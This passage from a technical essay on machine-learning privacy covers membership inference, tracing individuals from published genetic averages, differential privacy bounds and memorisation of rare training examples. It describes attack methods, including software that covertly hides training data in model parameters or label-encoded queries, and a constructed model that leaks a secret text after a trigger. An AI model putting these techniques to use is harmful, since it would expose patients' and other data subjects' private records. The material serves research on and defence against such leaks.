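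Long and colleagues attribute these leaks to a record's unique influence on the model. An unusual record is less exposed if the data contains several similar ones, because the attacker can't tell which of them produced the effect. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025), Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also found that the vulnerable records in models that generalise are often outliers within their class, such as noisy or hard-to-classify examples.

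### Accurate models that hide their training data

A dishonest supplier of training software can make a model leak far more without making it noticeably worse. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017), the supplier never sees the data or the training and has access only to the finished model.

One method hides training data in the last bits of a model's parameters. Each parameter is a 32-bit number, and many models work just as well if the last 20 or so bits are arbitrary. The software trains the model normally, compresses some of the training data, and writes it into those bits. Song and colleagues did this to a classifier that sorted online posts into 20 topics. They used 22 bits of each of its 2.6 million parameters to store 57 million bits, equivalent to 70% of the training data after compression. Its test accuracy was 80.60%, against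 80.58% for the ordinary model. Anyone who had the model file and knew the method could recover the stored posts exactly.

Another method works even if outsiders can only ask the model for predictions. The software adds artificial images to the training data and encodes real training images in their labels. The supplier can later generate the same artificial images, submit them to the finished model, and decode the real images from its answers. Song and colleagues hid 17 photos of faces this way in a model that classified faces as male or female. They needed 170,000 artificial images because each answer revealed one bit, and test accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 96.9%.

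The topic classifier did not generalise especially well to begin with, since all the models were at least 98% accurate on their training data, but the face classifier had only a small gap between training and test accuracy. Yeom and colleagues similarly marked each training record with three artificial inputs that only someone with a secret key could generate. Their larger MNIST models had a gap below two percentage points, yet an attacker with the key had an advantage of at least 90%. The hidden behaviour doesn't affect the gap because ordinary test images look nothing like the artificial ones.

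These experiments prove that no test of accuracy on new patients can establish that a model is private. They aren't evidence that ordinary training stores data in this way, because someone deliberately changed the training. The exposed digits in Long and colleagues' models are better evidence about ordinary training, but they show only that an attacker could tell that a few records were in the training set, not that an attacker could recover their contents.

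### Why differential privacy prevents overfitting

Differential privacy guarantees generalisation because it makes training stable, meaning that the model hardly depends on any single record. If we replace one training patient's record with a stranger's and train again, she is now new to the model, but its loss on her will be about the same as before. Averaging over all the patients shows that the training loss must be close to the loss on new people.

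The definition of differential privacy makes this precise. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so with $\delta = 0$ it changes the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$. Her expected loss can't rise by more than the same factor, and therefore

$$L_{\text{population}} \le e^{2\varepsilon} L_{\text{training}}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, if a model misclassifies 5% of its training patients on average, it misclassifies at most 6.1% of new ones on average. But the model may still be useless. For example, a program that ignores the data and always predicts a 50% chance of pneumonia is perfectly private and generalises perfectly.

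The reasoning doesn't work in reverse. As Yeom and colleagues explain, the average gap equals the average change in a person's loss when someone else replaces them in the training data. A small gap therefore means only that one number, averaged over everyone, is stable. Differential privacy limits the effect of every record on anything computed from the model, including an attacker's guess. Yeom and colleagues prove that when differential privacy is defined in terms of replacing one record, no membership attack can have an advantage above $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$. This bound is 10.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but it becomes useless once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.7.

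A method can generalise extremely well and still publish a patient's data, even if nobody designed it to leak. Suppose a disease is present exactly when a blood marker is above some unknown level, and a hospital with data on 10,000 patients uses the lowest reading among the sick ones as its cut-off. Publishing the cut-off then publishes one patient's exact reading. The rule is right about every training patient, and it is wrong about a new patient from the same population only if he is sick and has a lower reading than every sick patient in the data. Each of the 10,001 people is equally likely to be the sick person with the lowest reading, so the chance of an error on the new patient is at most 1 in 10,001.

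*Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees* (2016) shows that methods which build a model from a few selected training records, such as this one and support vector machines, satisfy even a strong form of generalisation. Under this form, someone who sees the output can't use it to find a simple yes-or-no property that is much more common in the sample than in the population. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) bounds what the selected records reveal about the rest. If 21 of 10,000 records are selected, they reveal at most about 214 bits about the other 9,979 patients combined, but the 21 patients themselves may be completely exposed. Smith adds that no differentially private method can learn a cut-off like the one for the blood marker if readings can be any real number.

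### Reusing the same data

Privacy can even improve accuracy about the population when analysts choose their questions based on earlier answers. Suppose the hospital's team tries many versions of its model, checks each on the same test patients, and uses the results to design the next version. Later versions may fit those particular patients, so the test scores become too high.

Smith illustrates this with pure noise. Each patient has a list of random yes-or-no features and a random diagnosis, so nothing can predict the diagnosis better than a coin flip. An analyst asks how often each feature agrees with the diagnosis in the sample, keeps those that agree more than half the time, and predicts the diagnosis by a majority vote of those features. Smith reports that this classifier seems to be right 55% of the time in the sample with one question for every ten patients, and 67% with as many questions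 as patients. Its accuracy on new patients is still 50%.

For $k$ questions that the analyst fixes in advance, exact answers from the sample have a typical largest error of about $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$ as estimates for the population. If the analyst adapts the questions, this can grow to about

$$\sqrt{k/n}.$$

Adding the right amount of noise to each answer reduces the error to about $\sqrt[4]{k}/\sqrt{n}$. For 100 questions about 10,000 patients, ignoring constant factors, the error is 3% instead of 10%. The noise helps because it hides quirks of the sample that would otherwise influence later questions.

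*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) established the link between differential privacy and this kind of reuse, and *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) gave a simpler proof with stronger bounds. Answers that are differentially private and accurate about the sample must also be accurate about the population, however the analyst chooses the questions. But according to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can use a dataset of $n$ records to accurately answer more than about $n^2$ adaptive questions from an adversary who knows the population.

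The hospital can get this benefit by restricting access to only part of its data. Smith describes an arrangement in which analysts see most of the records directly and use differential privacy only when they check their conclusions against a small test set. This keeps the test results valid, but it gives no privacy to the patients whose records the analysts can see.

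## When accuracy reveals who was in the data

A hospital can blur its counts and still describe the population well, but only for a limited number of answers. If a release covers enough attributes of each patient, an attacker can tell who was in the data, even when every figure is badly blurred and accurate only about the population. This reveals membership, a weaker leak than the reconstruction in Dinur and Nissim's theorems.

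### One person's share of an average

In 2008, Homer and colleagues demonstrated this with genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants that are more common in people with a disease. Researchers used to publish how common each variant was among their patients. Homer and colleagues showed that anyone who has a person's DNA and knows how common the variants are in the general population can use these figures to work out whether that person was in the patient group. According to *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, geneticists were surprised that one person's tiny contribution was enough. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, responded by restricting access to such statistics from studies they fund.

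To see how this is possible, suppose half the population carries each of $d$ variants, and the variants are independent of each other. Write +1 for a person who carries a variant and −1 for one who doesn't, so every population average is 0. In a study of $n$ patients, the average $q_j$ for variant $j$ will differ slightly from 0 by chance. With 10,000 patients, the typical difference is 0.01. The attacker multiplies each of the target's values $y_j$ by the published average and adds up the results:

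$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} y_j q_j.$$

This sum is called the inner product of the target's record and the published averages. If the target wasn't in the study, her values have nothing to do with the direction in which each average happened to drift. The positive and negative terms then cancel, except for a random remainder of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. If she was in the study, her own value makes up $1/n$ of each average and always pulls it towards her. This adds $1/n$ to every term, or $d/n$ in total. The signal is therefore larger than the random remainder by a factor of

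$$\frac{d/n}{\sqrt{d/n}} = \sqrt{d/n}.$$

When $d = n$, the signal is only one standard deviation, so the attacker will often be wrong. When $d = 25n$, the signal is five standard deviations. For 10,000 patients, this takes 250,000 variants, which is within the range of real genetic studies. Patients in the study then score about 25 and other people about 0, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group. An attacker who uses a cutoff of 12.5 misclassifies about 0.6% of each group.

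If some variants are more common than others, the attacker first subtracts the population average from both the target's value and the published figure. In their survey of attacks, Dwork and colleagues explain that the attacker can estimate these averages well enough from a reference group of about $n$ other people. The attack then works on every population whose attributes are independent and vary enough from person to person, as long as $d$ is larger than $n$ by a constant factor.

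### Adding noise

Suppose the hospital adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each average, which changes a typical count by about 500 patients out of 10,000. With 250,000 variants, the signal is still 25, but the random part of the score grows from 5 to about 50, so the attack fails.

However, the signal grows in proportion to $d$, and the random part grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. With 25 million attributes per person, patients in the data would score about 2,500, with a random part of about 500. The attacker would again have a margin of five standard deviations.

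A cleverer data holder might choose the errors to cancel the signal instead of making them independent. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proved that no choice of errors prevents the attack if there are enough attributes. Their attacker needs only the target's record $y$, the published averages $q$, and the record $z$ of one random person from the same population. The attacker concludes that the target was in the data if

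$$\sum_{j} y_j q_j - \sum_j z_j q_j > \sqrt{8d \ln(1/s)},$$

where $s$ is the largest acceptable chance of wrongly accusing an outsider. If $d$ is at least a constant times $n^2 \log(1/s)$, the attacker will almost certainly catch at least one of the $n$ people in the data.

The theorem allows very large errors. If the population averages are equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the published figures can be off by 1/3 on that scale. The hospital could report that 67% of patients have an attribute when the true share is 50%, an error of nearly 1,700 patients. By contrast, the Hadamard attack's guarantee required errors below 8.

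The theorem also measures accuracy against the population, and the published figures don't have to match the sample closely. So a hospital is still vulnerable to this attack even if its figures are accurate about people in general but vague about its own patients.

### Why tracking an unknown average gives people away

The argument behind this result comes from copyright protection. Suppose a film studio hides a different string of bits, called a fingerprint, in each copy it sells. Some buyers might combine their copies to make a pirated one. If all their copies have a 1 in some position, the pirated copy will have a 1 there too. Researchers designed sets of fingerprints for which this constraint is enough to identify at least one of the pirates. For $n$ buyers, the fingerprints have to be about $n^2$ bits long.

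In *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2014) noticed that a table of averages is like a pirated copy made from several fingerprinted ones. If every patient in the data has some attribute, any reasonably accurate average for it must be close to 1. So when the patients' records are fingerprints, an attacker can use the published averages to identify one of the patients.

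Real patients' records aren't designed to be fingerprints, but Dwork and colleagues showed that ordinary random records work almost as well as designed ones. Suppose a single attribute has an unknown population average $p$ between −1 and 1. The hospital sees its patients' values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each +1 or −1, and publishes a figure $f$. Let $g(p)$ be the average of $f$ over all the datasets that could come from a population with average $p$.

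If the figure is accurate, $g(p)$ has to rise from near −1 to near 1 as $p$ does. The hospital never sees $p$, so a higher $p can only affect the figure by giving more patients the value +1. An accurate figure must therefore tend to be higher in datasets with more +1s, which correlates it with the records of the particular patients in the dataset.

The formula for this correlation takes only a few steps. A patient has the value $x_i$ with probability $(1 + x_i p)/2$. If $p$ rises slightly, this probability changes, relative to its size, at the rate $(x_i - p)/(1 - p^2)$. Adding these rates over all the patients gives the relative change in the probability of the whole dataset. The slope of $g$ is the average of $f$ multiplied by that sum, so

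$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - p)\Big] = g'(p)\,(1 - p^2).$$

If the hospital publishes exact averages, then $g(p) = p$ and the slope is 1. The right side is $1 - p^2$, which averages 2/3 if every value of $p$ is equally likely. The $n$ patients share this total, so each has a correlation of about $2/(3n)$ with the published figure. If the figure can be off by up to $\alpha$, the total is still at least $2/3 - \alpha$, so an error of 1/3 removes at most half of the signal. Over $d$ attributes, the signal for an average patient adds up to at least $(2/3 - \alpha)\,d/n$, while the random part of the score is around $\sqrt{d}$. The signal exceeds the random part when $d$ reaches about $n^2$.

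The argument fails if the hospital already knows a lot about the population. If it knew the population averages exactly, it could publish those, but partial knowledge is enough. Suppose it knows that each average is either −1/2 or 1/2, and publishes whichever is closer to the average in its data. Replacing one patient will almost never change the published figure, so nobody can trace that patient. The theorem requires the hospital to be uncertain over a continuous range wider than the error it allows itself.

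### How many people an attacker can trace

An attacker can trace more people when the figures are more accurate. If every figure is within $\alpha$ of the population average, Dwork and colleagues show that an attacker with a larger reference group needs only about

$$d \approx \alpha^2 n^2$$

attributes and can trace about $1/\alpha^2$ people.

A hospital could reach the same accuracy by averaging over a random subsample of about $1/\alpha^2$ patients, which is 400 patients for $\alpha = 0.05$. Only patients in the subsample could be traced. The theorem implies that, given enough attributes, other methods with the same accuracy expose at least roughly as many people. However, the constants in the proof guarantee only one exposed person at $\alpha = 0.05$, so $1/\alpha^2$ indicates how the number of exposed people grows as $\alpha$ shrinks but doesn't predict the number itself.

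Subsampling protects most patients by leaving them out. If the published figures instead depend only on exact averages over all patients, every patient counts equally. With about $n^2$ attributes, an attacker can then trace every one of them with high probability.

The limit of $n^2$ is close to the best possible, because differentially private methods can publish almost that many averages with modest error. In terms of sample size, Bun and colleagues show that a private method needs about $\sqrt{d}$ records to estimate $d$ averages to within 1/3, while a method without privacy needs only about $\log d$. For a million attributes, ignoring constants, the private method needs 1,000 people and the other needs 14.

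### From averages to trained models

Some models must track averages to be accurate, even though they don't output them. The theorems about such models concern stochastic convex optimisation, a class of learning problems that includes logistic regression with coefficients of limited size.

In these problems, a learner receives $n$ random records from an unknown population and chooses a list of $d$ parameters $\theta$. The set of allowed choices is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The loss on each record is a convex function of the parameters, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Training therefore can't get stuck in a false minimum. The standard version also requires $\theta$ to have length at most 1, and the loss to change by at most $t$ when $\theta$ moves a distance $t$. Setting every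 parameter to zero, without looking at the data, then gives an excess risk of at most 1. Deep neural networks do not generally have convex losses, so these theorems don't cover them.

Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, study a very simple problem of this type. Each record $z$ is a list of $d$ yes-or-no attributes, coded as $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ so that the whole list has length 1. The loss is

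$$f(\theta, z) = -\sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_j z_j.$$

A model does well if it points in the same direction as the average record. If the population average is $\mu$, with length $\|\mu\|$, the best choice is $\theta = \mu/\|\mu\|$, which has an average loss of $-\|\mu\|$. Write $r$ for a model's excess risk. A model with a small $r$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{j} \theta_j \mu_j \ge \|\mu\| - r,$$

so its parameters have to track the unknown average, and the fingerprinting argument applies. The parameters must be correlated with the records that supplied them.

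The proof is harder than the one for published averages, because a model can be wrong about many individual attributes and still point in nearly the right direction. Attias and colleagues use populations in which every attribute is close to a coin flip. For $r = 0.01$, each attribute is present in between 44% and 56% of people. The model has to learn many weak tendencies at once, and it can learn them only from the sample.

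Without a privacy requirement, a good learner needs only about $1/r^2$ records to reach an excess risk of $r$, however many attributes there are. Attias and colleagues prove that if a learner reaches $r$ on every population with about this many records, then on some population an attacker can identify a number of its training records proportional to $1/r^2$. The attacker knows the population and sees only the model and the record in question. With enough attributes, the attacker can make the chance of wrongly identifying any of $n$ records from outside the training data as small as it likes.

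A sample-efficient learner therefore exposes a constant fraction of its training data, meaning that the fraction doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The theorem doesn't specify this fraction, which could be 50% or 0.1%. The theorem also requires the number of attributes, $d$, to be at least around $n^2 \log n$, which is close to a billion for 10,000 patients.

The share of exposed patients can be much smaller if the hospital has more data than it needs. With a million records and a target of $r = 0.01$, it could train on a random 10,000, and at most 1% of its patients would be at risk. But it would lose any extra accuracy from the other 990,000 records. A sample-efficient learner for this problem also can't build its model from a handful of selected records, as the blood-marker cut-off did. Attias and colleagues show that if such a learner works from a subset of its training data, that subset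 must be a constant fraction of the data.

### The line between private and traceable learners

Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* that, for the hardest convex problems, there is almost no middle ground where a learner is too accurate to be private but still leaks little.

The best excess risk that a learner can guarantee without privacy is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With differential privacy, it is about

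$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon n},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The table shows the two terms for 10,000 patients. Since a learner that ignores the data has an excess risk of at most 1, anything near 1 is useless.

| Parameters ($d$) | Excess risk without privacy | Added by privacy, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Added by privacy, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
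| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 | over 1 |

With a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 1$, a private learner can reach an excess risk of about 0.11, and nobody can reliably trace even one of its training records. Voitovych and colleagues show that, for some convex problem, every learner with an excess risk $r$ between about 0.01 and 0.1 is traceable on some population, and that the number of people exposed is a constant times $1/r^2$. Ignoring the constant, that is 400 people at $r = 0.05$ and all 10,000 at $r = 0.01$. The small gap between the private and traceable ranges comes from constants and logarithms.

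This also makes the result of Attias and colleagues apply to much smaller records. The condition for tracing is roughly $r < \sqrt{d}/n$, which is the same as

$$d > r^2 n^2.$$

The same formula appeared for published averages, with $\alpha$ in place of $r$. At the best possible accuracy, where $r = 1/\sqrt{n}$, tracing only requires $d$ to exceed $n$ by a constant factor, as in Homer and colleagues' attack. For 10,000 patients, that means tens of thousands of attributes instead of a billion.

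If $d$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon^2 n$, privacy adds less to the excess risk than sampling error does. A hospital fitting a 100-parameter model to data from 10,000 patients could have privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$ with little loss of accuracy, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a leak there.

These rates depend on measuring the length of $\theta$ the usual way, as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For many other measures of length, Voitovych and colleagues also find a threshold below which sample-efficient learners are traceable, but the best private excess risk is still unknown for some of these measures.

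### From membership to reconstruction

A membership test can only check a record that the attacker already has. Levi and Dagan showed how an attacker who designs the population can use such a test to reconstruct records.

Their attacker draws up a long list of possible records and makes the population uniform over it, so the hospital's patients are random draws from the list. For $n = 10{,}000$ patients and a failure chance of around 1%, the list has $n^2/0.01$, or 10 billion, records, which makes it unlikely that the same record is drawn twice. The attacker then runs the membership test on every record and keeps those that pass. If the test wrongly flags an outsider only once in a trillion times, 10 billion tests produce 0.01 false alarms on average, so everything the attacker keeps is almost certainly real training data. If the test detects a third of the training records, the attacker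 recovers about a third of the dataset.

This works for any learner, provided the membership test is this reliable on the constructed population. The reconstruction is rather weak, though, because the attacker already has a list that includes every patient's record. Picking one record out of 10 billion takes about 33 bits of information, even if the record is a million bits long.

Levi and Dagan therefore also describe a population with far too many possible records to list. It has 10 billion categories, and the records in each category share certain attributes that the attacker knows. The other attributes fall into blocks, and all the attributes in a block have the same value. For each category, the attacker reads the value of each block from the sign of a weighted sum of the model's parameters, then tests the resulting candidate record. Levi and Dagan conclude that, for the linear problem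 of Attias and colleagues, any learner with low excess risk on every population lets an attacker efficiently reconstruct a constant fraction of its training data on some population.

The conditions are severe. One is that the attacker chooses a different population for each learner. Levi and Dagan show that this is unavoidable at the standard sample size, because a learner can always be designed to protect samples from a single population specified in advance. The learner first checks whether the average of its data is close to that population's average. If so, it outputs the best parameters for that population, computed before seeing any data. Otherwise, it learns normally. Its excess risk is at most about four times higher, and on the specified population its output reveals almost nothing about the sample.

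The attacker also knows the population's average $\mu$. An attacker who doesn't can estimate what they need from fresh records, but the number required grows with both $n$ and $d$, and $d$ must be at least on the order of $n^8$. For 10,000 patients, this is $10^{32}$ attributes each, ignoring constants and logarithms. An attacker who didn't know $\mu$ would then need about $10^{16}$ fresh records, more than a million for every person alive.

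The condition on sample size causes a more basic problem. The theorem for the large population requires $n \le 1/(13{,}824\,r^2)$, so with 10,000 patients the learner's excess risk can be at most 0.000085. But Levi and Dagan's proof also uses a bound which implies that the training records' scores in the membership test must add up to at least $2r$ on average. For $n$ random records, no allowed choice of parameters can bring the average total above $144\,r^2\sqrt{n}$. Together, these give

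$$n \ge \frac{1}{5{,}184\,r^2},$$

which means that no learner with 10,000 records can guarantee an excess risk below about 0.00014. Since no learner satisfies both conditions, the theorem as stated doesn't apply to any. The two conditions differ only by a constant factor, so a revised proof might close the gap.

The version with a finite list does not have this problem. As long as no record is drawn twice, 10,000 draws from a randomly generated list look exactly like 10,000 draws from the original population, so the test of Attias and colleagues should work there too. An attacker could then pick out a constant fraction of the training data from a list of candidates. The evidence for efficient reconstruction without such a list is weaker than the theorem suggests.

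### Classification can expose far fewer people

Voitovych and colleagues show that standard classification doesn't have the same sharp line between private and traceable learners. In this setting, the model gives each case a yes-or-no label, the loss counts the mistakes, and the learner is measured against the best rule in some family.

The size of the family is measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "sick if the blood marker is above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single patient either way, but given two patients with different readings, no such rule labels the lower one sick and the higher one healthy. For a family with VC dimension $v$, Voitovych and colleagues show that learning is possible without letting any attacker trace more than about

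$$v \log^2 n$$

of the training records, up to a constant. For a linear rule with 20 attributes and a baseline, $v$ is 21. With a million patients, the bound is then about 4,000 people, or 0.4% of the data. With 10,000 patients, it is about 1,800, which is not such a small fraction.

For cut-off rules, even the logarithm drops out, so the number of traceable people stays below a constant however large the dataset is. Yet no differentially private method can learn these rules if the readings can be any real number, because their Littlestone dimension, which determines whether private learning is possible, is infinite. The hospital's cut-off for the blood marker exposed the patient whose reading was used as the cut-off, but it would not let anyone reliably trace most of the other 9,999.

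So the impossibility of private learning doesn't by itself mean that a useful model must expose many people. In the hard convex problems, the learner has to estimate many unknown averages, and each record contributes a little to all of them. But a learner placing a single cut-off needs only the few records near the boundary.

### What this means for one model

Levi and Dagan state that their results are about the worst case and do not show that a particular model trained on particular data is vulnerable. The same is true of the other theorems about learners, which fix the learner first and then choose a population that is hard for it. A real hospital's patients don't come from a population chosen to be hard for its software. The theorems rule out a training method that is both highly accurate and untraceable on every population, but a method could still be both on the population the hospital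 serves.

The theorems are most useful as a rough guide to which models to suspect of leaking. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 patients and wants privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$. For a logistic regression with 21 coefficients, privacy would add only about 0.0005 to an excess risk of 0.01, so the hospital has little reason to accept a leak. For a linear model that predicts disease from 500,000 genetic variants, privacy would add about 0.07. A training method that does much better than this on every population must be traceable on some of them, and the hospital would need evidence that its own population isn't one of those. The pneumonia network has 1.5 million parameters, which would be enough to raise suspicion if its loss were convex. Its loss isn't convex, so the theorems don't settle whether it must leak.

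The attack on published averages, by contrast, doesn't need a specially chosen population. With exact averages and a good reference group, it works on practically every population with independent attributes. Even when the averages are inaccurate, the limit on false accusations holds, because it depends only on the target and the reference person being independent draws from the same population. So if the test flags someone, that is evidence that they were in the data, but if it flags nobody, a different attack might still succeed. Nearby genetic variants tend to occur together, which makes false alarms more common than the formula allows. Anyone using the test on real data should first check its threshold on people they know were not in the study.

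## Rare cases and memorisation

The theorems about convex learning rely on specially chosen populations. Another line of research starts from the fact that in many real datasets, a large share of the cases are unusual. If only one patient in the data has a certain rare condition, a model can learn what that condition looks like only from her X-ray. An accurate model may then have to memorise part of her record, even if its designers want it to learn only general patterns.

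### Three measures of memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined label memorisation. Let $A$ be the training method, $S$ the training data, and $(x_i, y_i)$ one patient's X-ray and diagnosis. The method memorises her label to the extent of

$$\Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $h$ is the trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the data without her record. These are probabilities because training usually involves random choices. If models trained with her record always get her diagnosis right, and models trained without it get it right half the time, the value is 0.5. For a patient with a typical case of pneumonia it is near zero, since the model would learn the same thing from thousands of similar patients.

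Label memorisation, averaged over all patients, equals the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new cases. A few records can have high values even when this average is small.

Label memorisation always reduces the patient's privacy somewhat with respect to anyone who has her X-ray and can query the model. If they also know her diagnosis, they can guess that she was in the training data whenever the model predicts it correctly, and their advantage in the membership game for her record is exactly her memorisation value. If they don't know her diagnosis, they can query the model for it. At a memorisation value of 0.5, the model's answer will be right 50 percentage points more often than if the hospital had left her record out of the training data.

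A different measure counts bits of information. Imagine an observer who knows everything about the population $P$, including how common each condition is and how it looks on an X-ray, but doesn't know which patients are in the dataset $X$. Write $H$ for the observer's uncertainty in bits. The conditional mutual information

$$I(X; M \mid P) = H(X \mid P) - H(X \mid M, P)$$

is how much less uncertain the observer becomes about the dataset after seeing the model $M$. General medical knowledge doesn't count, because the observer already has it. If the value is high, someone with the model file, this background knowledge and unlimited computing power could learn a lot about the patients. A real attacker might not be able to learn any of it.

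Verbatim recall, or extraction, is the most obvious loss of privacy if the text or image was private. An attacker only needs to query the model, though they may have to find the right prompt.

A model can score high on one measure and low on another. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, compare extraction with counterfactual memorisation, which generalises Feldman's formula from correct labels to any bounded score. They construct a model that gives a secret text a higher score because it was in the training data, but gives so many alternatives the same probability that nobody can pick the secret out. Another model they construct outputs a secret text in full after a special trigger, although no test based on the text's probability in its normal context detects it. This second construction requires a dishonest trainer, as does the tampered software of Song and colleagues.

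### Why fitting single examples can pay

Invented numbers can illustrate Feldman's argument. Suppose 80% of the hospital's patients have common conditions that any decent model diagnoses well. Another 10% belong to 1,000 equally large rare subgroups, so each subgroup makes up one ten-thousandth of the population. The last 10% are one-off cases, and the hospital will almost certainly never see another like any of them. Everyone in a rare subgroup has the same diagnosis, but data from patients outside the subgroup predict it no better than a coin flip. Data from other patients are equally useless for predicting the diagnosis in a one-off case.

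Among 10,000 training patients, each rare subgroup appears once on average. By chance, about 368 subgroups don't appear at all, 368 appear exactly once, and 264 appear at least twice. The patients from subgroups that appear exactly once, plus the one-off cases, total about 1,368 patients who are each the only one of their kind in the data. The table compares a model that fits these single examples with one that ignores them and guesses.

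| Patients | Single examples in the data | Accuracy on new patients if the model fits them | Accuracy if it ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Rare subgroups | 368 | 81.6% | 63.2% |
| One-off cases | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

Fitting the 368 patients from rare subgroups raises accuracy for those subgroups by 18.4 points, or 1.84 points over the whole population. Fitting the 1,000 one-off cases doesn't raise accuracy. But the hospital has seen only one example of each, so it can't tell the two kinds apart and has to memorise all 1,368 labels to get the full 1.84 points.

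Feldman's theorem gives the general cost. If $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once in the data, then

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{single examples the model gets wrong}),$$

with the last term averaged over datasets. The lowest possible error here is that of the best method with the same data. In the hospital example, $\tau_1$ is about 0.000027, because 368 of the 1,368 patients come from subgroups with a frequency of 0.0001 and the rest from subgroups with a frequency near zero. A model that guesses gets 684 of them wrong, which costs 1.84%.

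A learner that doesn't fit single examples loses much accuracy only if many people belong to subgroups with a frequency near $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. Fitting much rarer subgroups improves accuracy very little, and much more common ones appear several times. Long-tailed distributions always have some subgroups in this range. Feldman's main example is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups, 50,000 records and ten possible labels, about 17% of the records are the only example of their subgroup. The best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these records has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

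The argument also explains why it can make sense to memorise mistakes. If 10% of the recorded diagnoses are wrong, the hospital can't tell a wrong diagnosis from a surprising but correct one when it has only one example. Fitting every example is still the best policy, though the gain shrinks by a fifth.

A model could learn from a patient's record, answer correctly for similar patients, and be made to give a wrong answer for her exact X-ray. It would be just as accurate on new patients, but would show no label memorisation under the formula. Feldman closes this loophole by assuming that a model treats a training record much like the rest of its subgroup, which is reasonable for ordinary training methods. The loophole would give the patient little protection anyway, since an attacker could submit a slightly altered copy of her X-ray.

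### A test on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, each on a random 70% of the training set. Each photo was in the training data of about 1,400 models and missing from about 600, and they compared how often each group classified it correctly. Applying the formula directly would have required millions of training runs, because the models would have to be retrained many times without each photo. They used the same method with 4,000 models each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

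About 32% of the ImageNet photos had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Many of the highly memorised photos were unusual examples of their class, and others were ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing that 32% from the training data lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random photos lowered it by about 2.6. So the memorised photos were somewhat more useful than average, as the theory predicts. A developer could still discard all of them, nearly a third of the dataset, and lose only about 3.4 points of accuracy, but the new model might memorise some of the remaining photos.

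Better evidence comes from matching individual training photos to the test photos they help classify. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training photo raised the chance of classifying a particular test photo correctly by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test photos, 774 of which were paired with only one training photo. Retraining without the training photos in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test photos fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. This result would be expected if each memorised photo is the only example of a small subgroup.

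Some of the effect is an artefact of how people collected the photos. In the pairs with an influence above 40 points, the strongest group, the two photos were almost always near-copies or came from the same set of shots. A hospital would get the same effect if it put one X-ray of a patient in the training data and another in the test data. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 40 points, and most of these showed similar things without coming from the same set. MNIST, whose digits vary much less, had only 35 pairs.

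### When a model must keep the whole record

A diagnosis of pneumonia is a single bit, so memorising it reveals little about the rest of the record. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which an accurate model must also retain most of the other details in the record, including those irrelevant to the task.

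In one task, each record is a list of $d$ yes-or-no attributes, and the model has to predict which subgroup a new person belongs to. Members of a subgroup share values for a small, randomly chosen set of attributes, and their other values are set by coin flips. The learner can't determine from a single example which attributes have shared values in that subgroup.

Brown and colleagues ran an experiment with 500 subgroups, 500 records and 1,000 attributes. Members of each subgroup shared about 170 attributes. Two members of the same subgroup agree on about 585 attributes, made up of the 170 they share and half of the other 830, while people from different subgroups agree on about 500, give or take 16. A model that keeps the full training records can therefore identify a new member's subgroup almost every time. If it kept only 100 attributes per record, a new member would typically match their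 own subgroup's example on 58 or 59 of them, but about a dozen other subgroups' examples would match just as well by chance. So the model has to keep most of the attributes, and about 83% of what it keeps is irrelevant to the subgroup.

Their theorem says that any learner whose error is within a small constant of the lowest possible must satisfy

$$I(X; M \mid P) \ge c\,n\,d$$

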